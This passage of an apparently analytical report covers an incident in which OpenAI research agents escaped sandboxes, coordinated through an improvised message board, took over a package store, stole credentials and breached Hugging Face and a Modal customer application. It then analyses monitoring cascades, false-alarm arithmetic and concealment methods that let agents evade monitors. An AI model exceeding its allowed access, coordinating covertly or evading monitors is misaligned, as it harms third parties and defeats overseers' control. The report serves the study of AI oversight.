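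The responders who traced the 27 June alert to the message board, and advised letting the test continue, had also worked out that agents were using the store as a route to other systems. By the first week of July, at least two groups of employees had seen the behaviour, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the message board or how much the communication mattered.

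The next warning was an outage late on 4 July, after the agents overloaded the store. Responders found an unauthorised administrator account and other evidence that agents had taken control of the store. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, replaced it with a rebuilt version and reported the vulnerability to the software's maker. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

OpenAI treated the outage as a security fault. It closed the hole the agents had used, which also wiped the message board, but the agents were still inclined to look for holes. Agents were on the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July and had built a new message board by that afternoon. OpenAI had trained the research model while the first board was available, and its later review found that such probing had become more common during training. If the responders had treated the outage as evidence of misalignment,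 they would have had a reason to keep the model out of use until someone understood its behaviour.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an intruder had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data. On 19 July a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity by accounts connected to the package store. On 20 July OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and had come across OpenAI's server name in its own investigation. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

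Hugging Face thus found the break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The agents' attempt to take over parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure triggered OpenAI's alert, but that attack played no part in the compromise of Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone after 13 July, OpenAI might have had to learn of its role from Hugging Face.

The alert, which arrived at 12:03 UTC, did not stop the agents at once either. At 14:43 agents were reading secrets that included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and at 16:35, four and a half hours after the alert, they were still extending their access. Monitoring, like the logs, has to be out of the agents' reach, because agents with those credentials might have been able to interfere with the tool that had detected them.

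### The delay between act and discovery

The times in OpenAI's technical report show roughly how long each act went unnoticed. The last row of the table adds the September case that Business Today reported, in which a monitor was reading the training run.

| What agents did | When | Who noticed, and when | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left the first note in the package store | 12 May | An internal team, around 26 May | About 2 weeks |
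| Reached the internet through the store | 26 May | The same team, at around the same time | Little or none |
| Took administrator control of the store | 26 June | Responders investigating the outage, 5 July | 9 days |
| Reached the internet again after the rebuild | 8 July | OpenAI, after the alert of 19 July | At least 11 days |
| Broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform | 9 July | OpenAI, after the alert of 19 July | At least 10 days |
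| Obtained secrets from Hugging Face's live systems | 11 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI made the connection on 20 July | Up to 5 days; 9 days |
| Stole the key that the store used to issue credentials | 13 July | OpenAI, after the alert of 19 July | At least 6 days |
| Reached the internet from a training run | September | A monitor reading the run | Within 15 minutes |

The short delay in the second row is misleading. An employee noticed quickly, but OpenAI did not stop the message board or the internet access, and agents were using both in June. A record of who noticed a problem also needs to include who could act on it.

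The drop from 11 days to 15 minutes seems to support wider monitoring, though some of the improvement probably has other causes. By September, OpenAI had tightened its networks, had people on call for this kind of event, and had good reason to take an alert seriously. The comparison also covers only two cases. Still, there is a simple reason wider monitoring would help. In September the monitor read the agent's record during the run, whereas in July OpenAI had to wait until an agent did something that a network security tool flagged as unusual.

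OpenAI learned of some of the agents' actions only because it had kept records of past runs. The first known case of an agent writing an arbitrary file to the package store dates from 20 April, before any of the signals that staff noticed. After the incident, OpenAI used its latest monitoring techniques to review millions of past runs and found more cases in which agents had improvised ways to communicate.

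### Would the present monitors have raised the alarm in time?

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring system, which has better coverage, would have caught the first relevant activity if it had been running in July, and would have paged the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems". The first confirmed disclosure of secrets from those systems was at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, so for the claim to hold, the page would have had to go out before 04:38 UTC on 10 July.

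| Event | Time (UTC) | Hours before the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the internet again | 8 July, 00:06 | 77 |
| Agents start a new message board | 8 July, 16:01 | 61 |
| An agent first runs its own code in the application on Modal | 9 July, 08:30 | 44 |
| Agents share Hugging Face users' credentials | 10 July, 09:41 | 19 |

The first three events came early enough, and none is hard to interpret. An agent that reaches the internet from a test without internet access has crossed a boundary, whatever its purpose. A monitor would also have had plenty to read, because the agents were candid in their reasoning. One noted that attacking Hugging Face with a leaked token was "arguably unauthorized", and others refused to join because what they saw on the board was clearly hacking. But if the monitor had missed the first three events and reacted only to the credentials, the team would have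 had 19 hours' warning and the claim would be false.

A monitor is also more likely to catch at least one misbehaving agent when there are many of them. If it catches only one bad run in five and its errors are independent, it has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of catching at least one of ten misbehaving agents. Real errors are seldom independent, because copies of one model reason similarly, so a monitor that misses one may miss them all.

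The main doubt about the claim is how OpenAI arrived at it. Investigators first established what the agents had done, then used that knowledge to improve the monitor's recall (the share of bad cases it flags) for the kinds of behaviour involved, and applied their latest techniques to old runs. A monitor prepared this way should do well on that incident. OpenAI has not published when the page would have gone out or how many false alarms the system would have raised on the same evaluation. False alarms matter because staff who receive dozens of false pages from a hacking test may start to ignore them.

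A fairer test would be to run the monitors as they were on 7 July, before anyone knew what to look for, on the records from the following days. Alternatively, OpenAI could improve a monitor using only the events of May and June and see whether it catches those of July. The September incident is better evidence than the replay because the monitor flagged a new event as it happened, although the event resembled those OpenAI had just spent weeks studying.

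The claim is also only about detection. In June the responders correctly identified the source of an alert but still let the test run, so OpenAI's later rule on pausing after serious alerts may matter as much as the monitor. Paging someone a little over a day before the Hugging Face breach would satisfy the claim, but it would have been too late to prevent the break-in to the application on Modal, which happened about 20 hours earlier.

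The claim is plausible but unproven, and it may understate the value of wider coverage. Agents left their first note in a training run in May. If a monitor had caught that note and the team had taken it seriously, the team would have had nearly 60 days to respond.

### How OpenAI widened its rule

OpenAI changed its rule in several steps over the following weeks. The rule distinguishes training and evaluation from inference, which is running a model to produce output for any purpose, including everyday work.

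| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI monitors or requires its teams to monitor |
|---|---|
| Before July | Most internal coding agents, long-running sessions and many frontier training runs |
| 7 August | All agentic uses of Astra, including training and evaluation |
| 18 August | Reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for every model of Sol's capability or higher; all inference with tools for Astra |
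| 3 September | Tool-using inference by Astra's outside customers as well, with some exceptions |

The word "universal" comes from OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the day after the company concluded that Astra might have critical cyber abilities. Astra had no part in the attack on Hugging Face and had not caused a comparable incident, but OpenAI gave it the widest monitoring coverage because of what it might be able to do.

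The rule is narrower for other models, because only Astra-class models must be monitored during all tool-using inference. A researcher who uses Sol to run an experiment is doing neither training nor evaluation, so the run may fall outside the rule unless the separate monitoring of coding agents covers it. The rule doesn't cover models weaker than Sol at all. Sol agents took part in the Hugging Face attack and copied private data into a public dataset, so OpenAI already knows that serious misbehaviour occurs at this threshold. A slightly weaker model with the same tools could plausibly do some of the same things. OpenAI's technical report states a goal of monitoring all workloads in which a model has tools, which suggests that the company sees the present rule as an interim step.

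To apply the threshold, OpenAI must also know how capable each model is. A model improves continually during training, so one version may be above the threshold when a version saved a week earlier was below it. The safest reading of the rule would cover, from the start, any training run that might produce a Sol-level model.

A developer must also know which models are running. By 23 July, OpenAI's teams reported that they had shut down all workloads involving the family of research models behind the incident. On 29 July the company found another saved version from the same family, still in light use, and shut it down too. The teams had missed it even though they were looking for these models during a company-wide emergency. If a coverage figure is calculated from an incomplete list of workloads, it will be too high, and readers won't be able to detect the error from the figure alone.

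OpenAI has made the rule harder to ignore by pausing workloads that don't comply. A team cannot start its runs until it connects them to the monitor, so forgetting to do so delays the runs instead of leaving them unmonitored. OpenAI also plans automated probes that regularly test whether its controls are working, and decoys that raise an alert when an agent touches them. The probes would check for broken monitors, which can exist even when a written rule requires monitoring everywhere.

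Cost is the obvious reason to leave some runs unmonitored. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute of the runs it covers, though the figure varies widely between workloads. At that rate, monitoring $1 million worth of agent runs would cost about $200,000, while monitoring only one run in 100 would cost about $2,000. As developers run more agents, they will be more tempted to monitor only a sample or to exempt workloads that seem safe.

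Even if a monitor reads every run, it may miss what happens between runs. In July one agent recognised that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and went ahead. A monitor that read only the first agent's run would have seen it follow an instruction from an unknown source. To recognise that supposedly separate agents were directing one another, the monitor would have needed to compare several runs or watch the message board.

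### Customers, outside testers and copied models

Once customers have a model, the developer no longer controls how they connect it to tools or what they allow it to keep. In its summary of the Astra launch, OpenAI says it has added misalignment monitoring to all tool-using inference in the external deployment. Its system card and developer guide describe narrower coverage, and most of the differences concern the API, through which customers' software sends requests to the model.

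| How a customer uses Astra | Does the monitor read it? | Can it stop the agent automatically? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT or Codex | Yes | Yes, by pausing or ending the conversation |
| Responses API, with a mechanism that preserves the conversation's context | Yes | Yes |
| Responses API, without such a mechanism | Yes, one request at a time | No, though the customer can receive alerts |
| Chat Completions API | No | No |

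In the third case, nothing links each request to the one before. OpenAI acknowledges that the system then cannot assemble the requests into a complete trajectory. An agent could read a confidential file in one request and upload it in the next, and each request might look harmless alone. The run counts as covered only if coverage means that a monitor read every request, rather than the run as a whole.

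OpenAI does not run this monitor on the Chat Completions API, an alternative interface, because Astra cannot reason and use tools at the same time there. An agent that acts without reasoning first is probably less capable of an elaborate attack, and the monitor would have no chain of thought to read. But the interface seems to allow tool calls without reasoning, which this monitor would not cover. Other safety checks still apply there.

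OpenAI's descriptions of the third row don't quite agree. Its developer guide and system card list these requests as monitored. Its help page says the Responses API is monitored when a request uses one of the context-preserving mechanisms, and a customer who read only that page would conclude that other requests are not. The guide and system card are more detailed and probably right, but a customer deciding whether to install its own monitor needs a clear answer.

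Privacy commitments also limit monitoring. Under Zero Data Retention, OpenAI does not keep an eligible customer's prompts or the model's responses after processing a request. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the safety systems compatible with this promise in August judged each interaction separately, even though some serious risks become visible only across several interactions. OpenAI was previewing Private Safety Processing, a method meant to strengthen safeguards across interactions without breaking the promise.

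Astra's monitor can still read these customers' requests as it processes them. If it ends a chat, however, OpenAI cannot give the customer a detailed explanation, and it advises the customer to check the work the agent has already done. OpenAI also has no stored conversations to reread when it later discovers a new kind of misbehaviour. It found many of the early signs of the Hugging Face incident by rereading stored conversations. Customers have good reasons to want their data deleted, and a hospital or bank may have no choice, but a violation that the monitor misses the first time will probably stay hidden from OpenAI unless the customer notices it.

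Outside testers often receive a model before its release, sometimes with fewer safeguards, and run it on their own systems. AISI ran the July tests in which agents went beyond their limits 19 times. In August, OpenAI promised to give its testing partners recommended security controls for higher-risk work. This is weaker than the rule for OpenAI's own teams, which must pause workloads that do not comply. One reason to leave testers some freedom is that a developer that can read everything an evaluator does might learn the test and train for it. An evaluator could keep that independence by running its own monitor.

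Nobody can apply a developer's coverage rule to open-weight models, because anyone can download them and run them without a monitor. The company that trained the model receives no record of what the copies do. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to soon reach abilities comparable to those of the July agents. Responsibility for monitoring an open-weight agent falls on whoever runs it and on the companies whose systems it may attack. When the July agents attacked Hugging Face, it detected the intrusion without seeing any of their reasoning.

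Legislation has so far focused on managing risks and reporting incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and to report serious incidents without undue delay. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from using their models internally. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days of discovering them. Neither law requires developers to monitor a minimum share of agent runs. Because California's deadline runs from discovery, a developer with poor monitoring coverage may discover incidents later and so have more time before it must report them.

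## How a monitor detects rare bad behaviour, and how often it errs

Nearly all the runs a monitor reads contain nothing wrong. In OpenAI's March figures, at most about one trajectory in 10,000 set off a moderate-severity alert. A monitor errs when it misses a bad run, which lowers its recall, or when it flags a harmless one. The share of harmless runs it flags is its false positive rate. When bad runs are this rare, even a low false positive rate can produce more alarms than people can read. Goodfire, a company that sells tools for inspecting models' internals, reports in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) that Anthropic's recent investigation of cybersecurity incidents covered 481 million transcripts. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of them would raise 4.8 million false alarms.

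### What a monitor can read

An agent's actions and their results are the evidence most directly connected to harm. They include every command the agent issued, every file it changed and every reply it received, and a monitor can read them even if the model's maker keeps the reasoning private. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026), which proposes a way to audit finished runs against written rules, relies only on observable actions.

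An agent's actions often don't reveal its motive. An agent that deletes a log file may be freeing disk space or hiding something. The transcript can also be incomplete. If an agent runs a downloaded script, the transcript may contain only the word "done" even though the script contacted an outside server. For sensitive workloads, OpenAI therefore compares the transcript with network logs and system telemetry (automatic measurements from the machines involved).

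An agent's chain of thought can show a monitor why the agent acted. An agent may take a harmless-looking action for a bad reason that appeared earlier in its reasoning, as Huang, Wang and colleagues explain in *Stress Testing Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Against Covert Misalignment* (2026). OpenAI found in 2025 that monitors caught more when they could read the reasoning as well as the actions. But a model may leave incriminating reasoning out of its chain of thought, and *Astra is hard to monitor* reports OpenAI's concern that this evidence is getting worse. Outsiders often can't read the reasoning. Huang and colleagues built their test agents on four open-weight models because GPT and Claude do not expose their full reasoning.

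Activations are the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text, whether or not it writes down what it is doing. Reading them takes little extra computation because the model computes them anyway. However, a suspicious pattern in them doesn't show which file the agent opened or whether anyone had given it permission. Only someone who runs the model, usually its developer or a host of open-weight models, can read its activations, so a company that rents a model over the internet has to work with text.

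### Training an activation classifier

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes a list of numbers called activations, often thousands of them. An activation classifier, or probe, turns such a list into a score. To train one, a developer collects examples in which the behaviour occurs and similar examples in which it does not, runs the model on both sets and records the activations. The developer then looks for a set of weights, or direction, that separates the two groups.

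Goodfire used one of the simplest methods to find a direction for reward hacking. It averaged the activations for each group of simple, artificial code examples and subtracted one average from the other:

*w* = average for cheating examples − average for honest examples

The score of a new token with activations *h* is then *w* · *h*, found by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products. Suppose each list had only two numbers, and the cheating examples averaged (3, 1) while the honest ones averaged (1, 1). The direction *w* is (2, 0), so the second number, which doesn't differ between the groups, doesn't affect the score. The point halfway between the averages scores 4, so a token with activations (2.8, 4), which scores 5.6, falls on the cheating side.

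The developer also has to combine the scores of many tokens into a verdict on the run. If one token above the threshold flags a run, and each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding it, a run of 50,000 harmless tokens has about a 5% chance of a false alarm. Keeping that chance to 1% would require a threshold that only one harmless token in five million exceeds. Real figures would differ because neighbouring tokens get similar scores. Averaging scores over longer stretches smooths out isolated spikes, but it may also hide a brief violation. OpenAI warned Astra's users that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks. It didn't attribute this to the probes, but a long run gives any detector more chances to make a mistake.

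To learn what its direction represented, Goodfire looked for the internet passages that activated it most strongly. One described computer processors designed to do well in speed tests, and another described a system that cheated at converting aerial photographs into maps by hiding information in the images. The direction seems to represent gaming a measure in general, although Goodfire derived it from code. This breadth may help explain why the probes caught reward hacking that chain-of-thought monitors missed. It could also cause false alarms, because the direction responds to text that only describes cheating. An agent asked to write a history of exam fraud might produce the same signal.

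Goodfire tested three open-weight models on three agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs. A developer can check a detector much more easily at those rates than when one run in 100,000 is bad. Goodfire also defined reward hacking broadly, and its examples include models reasoning about hidden tests and reproducing a remembered solution when told to solve the problem themselves. The company has a commercial interest in the method, so its optimism about monitoring every training run this way needs independent support.

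### OpenAI's cascade, from probe to person

Having a powerful model read everything closely would be expensive, so developers arrange monitors in a cascade. A detector that is cheap to run screens all the traffic, and each later stage examines fewer cases more closely. In the system that OpenAI outlined in August 2026, the cascade began with activation classifiers that ran on every token the model generated. OpenAI published a more detailed post on 29 October, and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes the four automated layers in that post.

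Layer 0 consists of the probes. OpenAI tunes them to catch as many problems as possible and accepts the resulting false alarms. OpenAI also sends a random 5% of unflagged traffic to the next layer, because it is still evaluating whether the probes detect unknown forms of misalignment.

Layer 1 is a model that reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, with the same context the agent had when it acted. It looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations.

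Layer 2 is an investigative agent. It can look up an evaluation's purpose, read the available transcripts from earlier in the run and reconstruct the order of events. It can also write and run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. OpenAI has a security investigator for incidents that someone may need to stop, such as a sandbox escape, and an alignment investigator for behaviour that deserves study even if it isn't immediately dangerous.

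Layer 3 covers sensitive workloads, including evaluations, reinforcement learning and employees' use of Codex. It checks the transcript against network logs, telemetry and information from past incidents before the security investigator decides whether to alert a person. For other workloads, the Layer 2 security investigator can alert people directly. When paging is on, high-priority security alerts typically reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes.

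The case of the agent that edited a forbidden test file while repairing a pricing program shows how the layers could divide the work. A probe might react when the agent began reasoning about changing the expected prices. The Layer 1 reviewer would find the instruction that forbade the edit, and an investigator could confirm that nobody had later lifted the ban. Because the agent never left its sandbox, the security investigator would have no reason to page anyone, but the alignment investigator could still record a case of reward hacking.

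In the October description, unlike the August one, frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal Codex traffic skip the probes and go straight to Layer 1. NDTV Profit attributes this to the sensitivity of the probes, which may mean that they flagged so much of this traffic that screening it saved little. OpenAI therefore relies on a model that reads text to make the first judgement for some of its most sensitive workloads.

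*Misalignment classifiers*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, makes a distinction similar to the split between security and alignment investigators. A control monitor is meant to reduce the risk from an agent, whereas a misalignment classifier detects whether the agent knowingly tried to break its developer's rules. If an agent wipes a database by mistake, only the control monitor should flag the run. The classifier should flag any run in which an agent knowingly breaks a rule, even a trivial one that poses little risk. Recall figures for the two aren't comparable because they are measured against different sets of bad cases.

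### What carries over from cascades against misuse

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published similar cascades for catching people who misuse their models. Anthropic's system is called Constitutional Classifiers++, while Google DeepMind developed probes for its Gemini models. *AI safety at the frontier*, a digest of research from January 2026, compares them:

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
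| Layers that the probes read | All | One, in the middle of the model |
| Text that the system judges | The request and the answer | The request only |
| Target | Help with chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons | Help with cyberattacks |
| Reported result | Strong performance against testers who tried to defeat it | Known jailbreaks still succeed more than 1% of the time with every method |

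A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. The results do not show which design is better because, according to the digest, cyberattacks are the harder subject. An attacker and a program's owner can use identical wording to ask for a flaw in the program to be found.

Both systems start with probes and pass doubtful cases to a language model, and the same arrangement applies to misalignment. According to the digest, probes are now a practical part of the safeguards on leading models, so a developer can reasonably expect them to handle heavy traffic.

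Monitoring only the request is not enough for agents. In the pricing run, the developer asked for an ordinary repair and the agent introduced the violation, so even a perfect judge of requests would have passed it. Judging only the subject matter is not enough either. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous in almost any conversation, but reading a colleague's files may be routine or a serious breach, depending on who allowed it.

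According to the digest, neither system addresses the possibility that reinforcement learning could teach a model to evade a probe. A malicious user can reword a request many times but cannot change the model's weights. Because training does change them, a probe that works against users might still fail after further training.

Ready-made guard models, such as Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard, have a related limit. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes these two as classifiers that take a policy as input and output "safe" or "unsafe", but they often work only with their own list of harms. The versions in its experiments had no category for an agent that follows a prompt injection (an instruction hidden in material the agent reads).

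### Ten million runs, a hundred of them bad

Suppose a developer has 10 million trajectories, of which 100 are bad. An activation classifier screens all 10 million with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate. A reviewer model then reads the flagged trajectories, with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate.

| | Bad runs | Harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| The classifier flags | 95 | 99,999 |
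| The reviewer flags as well | 85.5 | 100 |

About 86 bad runs and 100 harmless ones reach people, so 46% of the alerts are real. With the classifier alone, people would receive about 100,000 alerts, and roughly one in 1,050 would be real. The reviewer removes 99.9% of the false alarms but also dismisses nine or ten of the bad runs that the classifier caught.

If *b* is the share of all runs that are bad, *R* the recall of the whole cascade and *F* its false positive rate, the share of alerts that are real is

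*bR* / (*bR* + (1 − *b*)*F*)

In the example, *b* is 0.00001, *R* is 0.855 and *F* is 0.00001. If only ten runs in 10 million were bad and the cascade worked just as well, people would receive about nine real cases and 100 false ones, and the share of real cases would fall to 8%. So if a developer makes its agents better behaved, a larger share of alarms will be false even though the monitor hasn't changed.

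### When the stages make the same mistakes

This calculation assumes that the classifier and the reviewer make independent errors, but a run that is hard for one to judge may well be hard for the other.

The cascade loses fewer bad runs when both stages miss the same ones, because a run drops out if either stage misses it. Suppose the classifier misses five of the 100 bad runs, and the reviewer would miss ten if it read them all, including those five. Then 90 bad runs reach people, slightly more than the 86 in the table.

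Overlapping errors do much more harm when one detector is meant to catch what another misses. Suppose the classifier and the reviewer both read every run, and an alarm from either alerts a person. If their errors are independent, both would miss only 0.5% of bad runs (5% × 10%). If the reviewer misses everything the classifier misses, that rises tenfold to 5%. Alerting a person on either alarm would also produce far more false alarms, since the classifier alone produces almost 100,000.

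Both stages may fail to detect some unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. If both miss the same 40 of the 100 bad runs for this reason, and work as stated on the other 60, only 51 bad runs reach people.

If the classifier and the reviewer wrongly flag the same runs, false alarms would overwhelm the people who check the alerts. The reviewer wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless runs, which is about 10,000 if it reads every run. If the classifier also flags all of those, 10,000 false alarms reach people instead of 100, and fewer than one alert in 100 is real. This overlap is plausible because the attack code in an authorised hacking exercise could trigger both a probe and a model reading the transcript.

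A developer can reduce the overlap by giving the stages different evidence. A probe reads activations and a reviewer reads text, so they should be less likely to fail together than two copies of one model reading the same transcript. OpenAI's Layer 3 adds records from outside the conversation. Human reviewers may not be very independent, because they often read the same text. In an experiment by Huang and colleagues, reviewers with training in computer science could not reliably spot runs in which agents concealed a harmful task.

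### What a cascade costs

The cost of monitoring, as a fraction of the cost of running the agents, is

(*c*₀ + *f*₁*c*₁ + *f*₂*c*₂ + …) / *a*

Here *a* is the average cost of an agent run, *c*₀ is the cost of running the probes on it, *c*₁ is the cost of a review, and *c*₂ is the cost of an investigation. A share *f*₁ of all runs reaches the reviewer, and a share *f*₂ of all runs reaches the investigator.

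Suppose the probes cost 0.5% as much as the agent run and a review costs 30% as much. In the example, about 1% of runs reach the reviewer, so the overhead is 0.5% + 0.3% = 0.8%. So few runs reach an investigator that investigations would add little to the overhead even if each cost ten times as much as the run. If the developer also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the unflagged runs, as OpenAI does, the overhead rises to about 2.3%. If the developer drops the probes and the reviewer reads every run, the overhead is 30%.

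At these invented prices, OpenAI's estimate of roughly 20% would mean that the reviewer read about 65% of the runs. OpenAI's real prices could be very different, but the estimate makes more sense if a model reads much of the traffic, as it now does for reinforcement learning and Codex. The newsletter thezvi quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to its new monitoring systems and to alignment research.

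A monitor that checks many rules can also save money by not rereading the run for each one. *Write Once, Check Many* proposes a ledger that describes a finished run once, so that later checks can work from the description. If a run has 100,000 tokens and a monitor reads it separately for each of 11 categories, it reads 1.1 million tokens. With a ledger of 3,000 tokens, it reads about 133,000. However, if the ledger omits a detail, every later check will lack it too.

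The formula leaves out the time people spend reviewing alerts. If each alert takes half an hour, the 186 alerts in the example take 93 hours. With the 10,000 shared false alarms, the total would be about 5,000 hours, more than two people can work in a year.

### Why recall is hard to measure

People can check the alerts and count how many were false. To measure recall, they would also need to know how many bad runs nobody flagged. In the example, the classifier misses five bad runs among the 9.9 million it lets through, so someone picking from those at random would have to read about 2 million to find one.

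OpenAI's random 5% sample partly addresses this problem. In the example, it would send about 495,000 unflagged runs to the reviewer, five times as many as the classifier flags. It would have only a 23% chance of including any of the five missed cases, so it is a poor way to catch them, but it can put an upper limit on how many there are. When a random sample of *n* runs contains no bad ones, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. If the sample of 495,000 contained no bad runs, there could still be as many as 60 among the 9.9 million unflagged runs. The classifier's recall could then be as low as 61% (95 out of 155) instead of 95%. This limit also assumes that the reviewer recognises every bad run in the sample. If the reviewer misses the same kinds of bad runs as the probes, the sample will appear clean however many of them there are.

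A developer can find more cases of bad behaviour by searching where they are likely to be. OpenAI's *Alignment Research Blog* describes a method called LASER, which combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out data worth evaluating. Searching this way makes better use of reviewers' time, but the developer can't use the results to estimate how common the cases are without correcting for how it selected them. The search may also miss misbehaviour that does not resemble the cases it started with.

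OpenAI tests its monitoring system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also uses red-teaming and audits of current internal traffic. With simulated or planted cases, the developer knows the right answer and can produce as many cases as it likes. If a monitor catches 95 of 100 planted cases, its recall on such cases is probably between 89% and 98%. But that range does not apply to real cases, which may be harder to spot, as OpenAI conceded about its March sabotage test.

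Models may also recognise that a planted case is artificial. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that an environment that looked realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as a test. The effect on behaviour is hard to predict, and models do not always behave better when they suspect a test. OpenAI found that models with high rates of "metagaming", or reasoning about the test itself, respected warnings less often in tests than in comparable production settings. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in production, so the tests were useful for comparing models. Test awareness also makes a monitor's task harder, because a run full of thoughts about being tested may contain different clues from a real violation.

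Replays test a monitor on records of real misbehaviour. In October OpenAI said that its alert in the Hugging Face incident would have come about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach, a detail missing from its August claim. If the escape was the one at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, the alert would have come about 76 hours before the first confirmed disclosure of Hugging Face's secrets, so OpenAI may have been stating its lead cautiously or counting from another event. OpenAI ran the replay itself, with the advantage of hindsight, and no independent validation has appeared. The records of 700 attacking agents also mostly concern a single episode, so they are weak evidence of recall on other kinds of misbehaviour.

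Reports from people can reveal failures that nobody thought to look for. OpenAI used staff reports in March, and it has also used reasoning models to search users' reactions for signs that a model had failed them, including signs the users were unaware of. But many of the runs that matter most have no user to react. For example, nobody was conversing with the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July.

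Low recall weakens the reassurance that a developer can take from finding nothing. Redwood Research's *SOTA alignment assessments* makes this argument about tests before release, and the arithmetic is the same for monitoring. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden fault. An assessment that would detect the fault 95% of the time finds nothing, which reduces the chance to about 0.6%. If it would detect the fault only half the time, the chance falls to just 5.3%. (Both figures assume that the assessment never raises a false alarm.)

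### Which designs detect more

Trajectories are often too long for a monitor to judge well in one reading, so researchers have tried several ways of dividing the work. Huang and colleagues, whose paper appeared in November 2026, compare these designs:

| Design | How the monitor reads a run | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass | The whole trajectory at once | A brief but important detail |
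| Hierarchical | Summarises each segment separately, then combines the summaries | A plan spread over steps that look harmless alone |
| Sequential | Reads one window after another and carries its findings forward | How an odd step fits into the whole run |
| Hybrid | Combines hierarchical and sequential reading | How much weight each signal deserves |

The paper adds a design of its own, Bayesian Trajectory Monitoring. A language model first judges how plausible it is that the whole run is misaligned, looking only at broad features such as whether the agent stayed on its task. It then gives each critical segment two scores, one for how well the segment fits a misaligned agent and one for how well it fits a harmless one. If *r* is the overall plausibility and *m* and *h* are a segment's two scores, the monitor computes

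log(*r* / (1 − *r*)) + the sum of log(*m* / *h*) over the critical segments

and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Suppose the monitor gives the pricing run an overall plausibility of 0.3, because repairing code is what the user asked for. The edit to the test file gets 0.8 and 0.2, and the final report, which leaves the edit out, gets 0.6 and 0.5. With natural logarithms, the total is −0.85 + 1.39 + 0.18 = 0.72, which converts to a score of 0.67. A run that looks acceptable overall can thus still raise an alarm because of one segment.

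The formula starts from even odds that a run is bad, so a score of 0.67 means a 67% chance of misalignment only if half of all runs are bad. If one run in 100,000 is bad, the same evidence raises the chance to about one in 49,000. The formula also treats the segments as independent evidence, so if ten segments reflect the same harmless quirk, the monitor counts it ten times.

Huang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet as monitors on 41 tasks, each of which paired an ordinary assignment with a hidden harmful one. The monitors missed about 60% of runs when agents used the paper's method of concealment, and 24% to 28% when they used an earlier method. These rates are higher than a monitor's average miss rate on single runs, because each method had five attempts at every task and the new method kept the successful run that looked least suspicious to the monitor.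 If all five attempts succeeded and the errors were independent, a monitor that caught 83% of single attempts would still miss at least one of the five in about 60% of tasks.

The Bayesian design did much better. Huang and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen bad run higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. With the Bayesian design, the average AUC of the commercial monitors rose from 0.26 to 0.91, and that of Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, rose from 0.40 to more than 0.93. The starting values are below chance, probably because the concealed runs were chosen because the existing monitors had given them low scores. Any different design might do better on such runs, so a fairer comparison would let the agents adapt to the Bayesian monitor too.

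Other experiments suggest that how a monitor receives and reports evidence matters as much as the monitor's size. According to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Arike and colleagues found in 2026 that monitors often do better when they see less of the record. They addressed this by extracting the relevant material before evaluating it. This may be consistent with the finding that access to reasoning helps, since a monitor could benefit from a few revealing sentences and still lose track in 100 pages of routine output.

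*Write Once, Check Many* cites work by Kale and colleagues in which combining hierarchical and sequential reading helped weaker models monitor stronger agents. This could help a developer that distrusts its newest model and wants an older one to check it. Storf and colleagues found that rewriting a monitor's instructions soon stops improving its performance, and that graded scores work better than yes-or-no verdicts. Graded scores also let a developer move the threshold when there are too many alerts to handle.

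Most agent monitoring needs a far lower false positive rate than the one Huang and colleagues report. At a false positive rate of 5%, the Bayesian monitor caught 74% of the bad runs. On the 10 million trajectories above, it would flag 74 real cases along with 500,000 false alarms. A developer could use such a monitor to choose which runs to investigate, but to page people directly it would need a false positive rate thousands of times lower, and at that rate it could catch far fewer than 74% of the bad runs.

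## Checking single actions, whole trajectories and finished sessions

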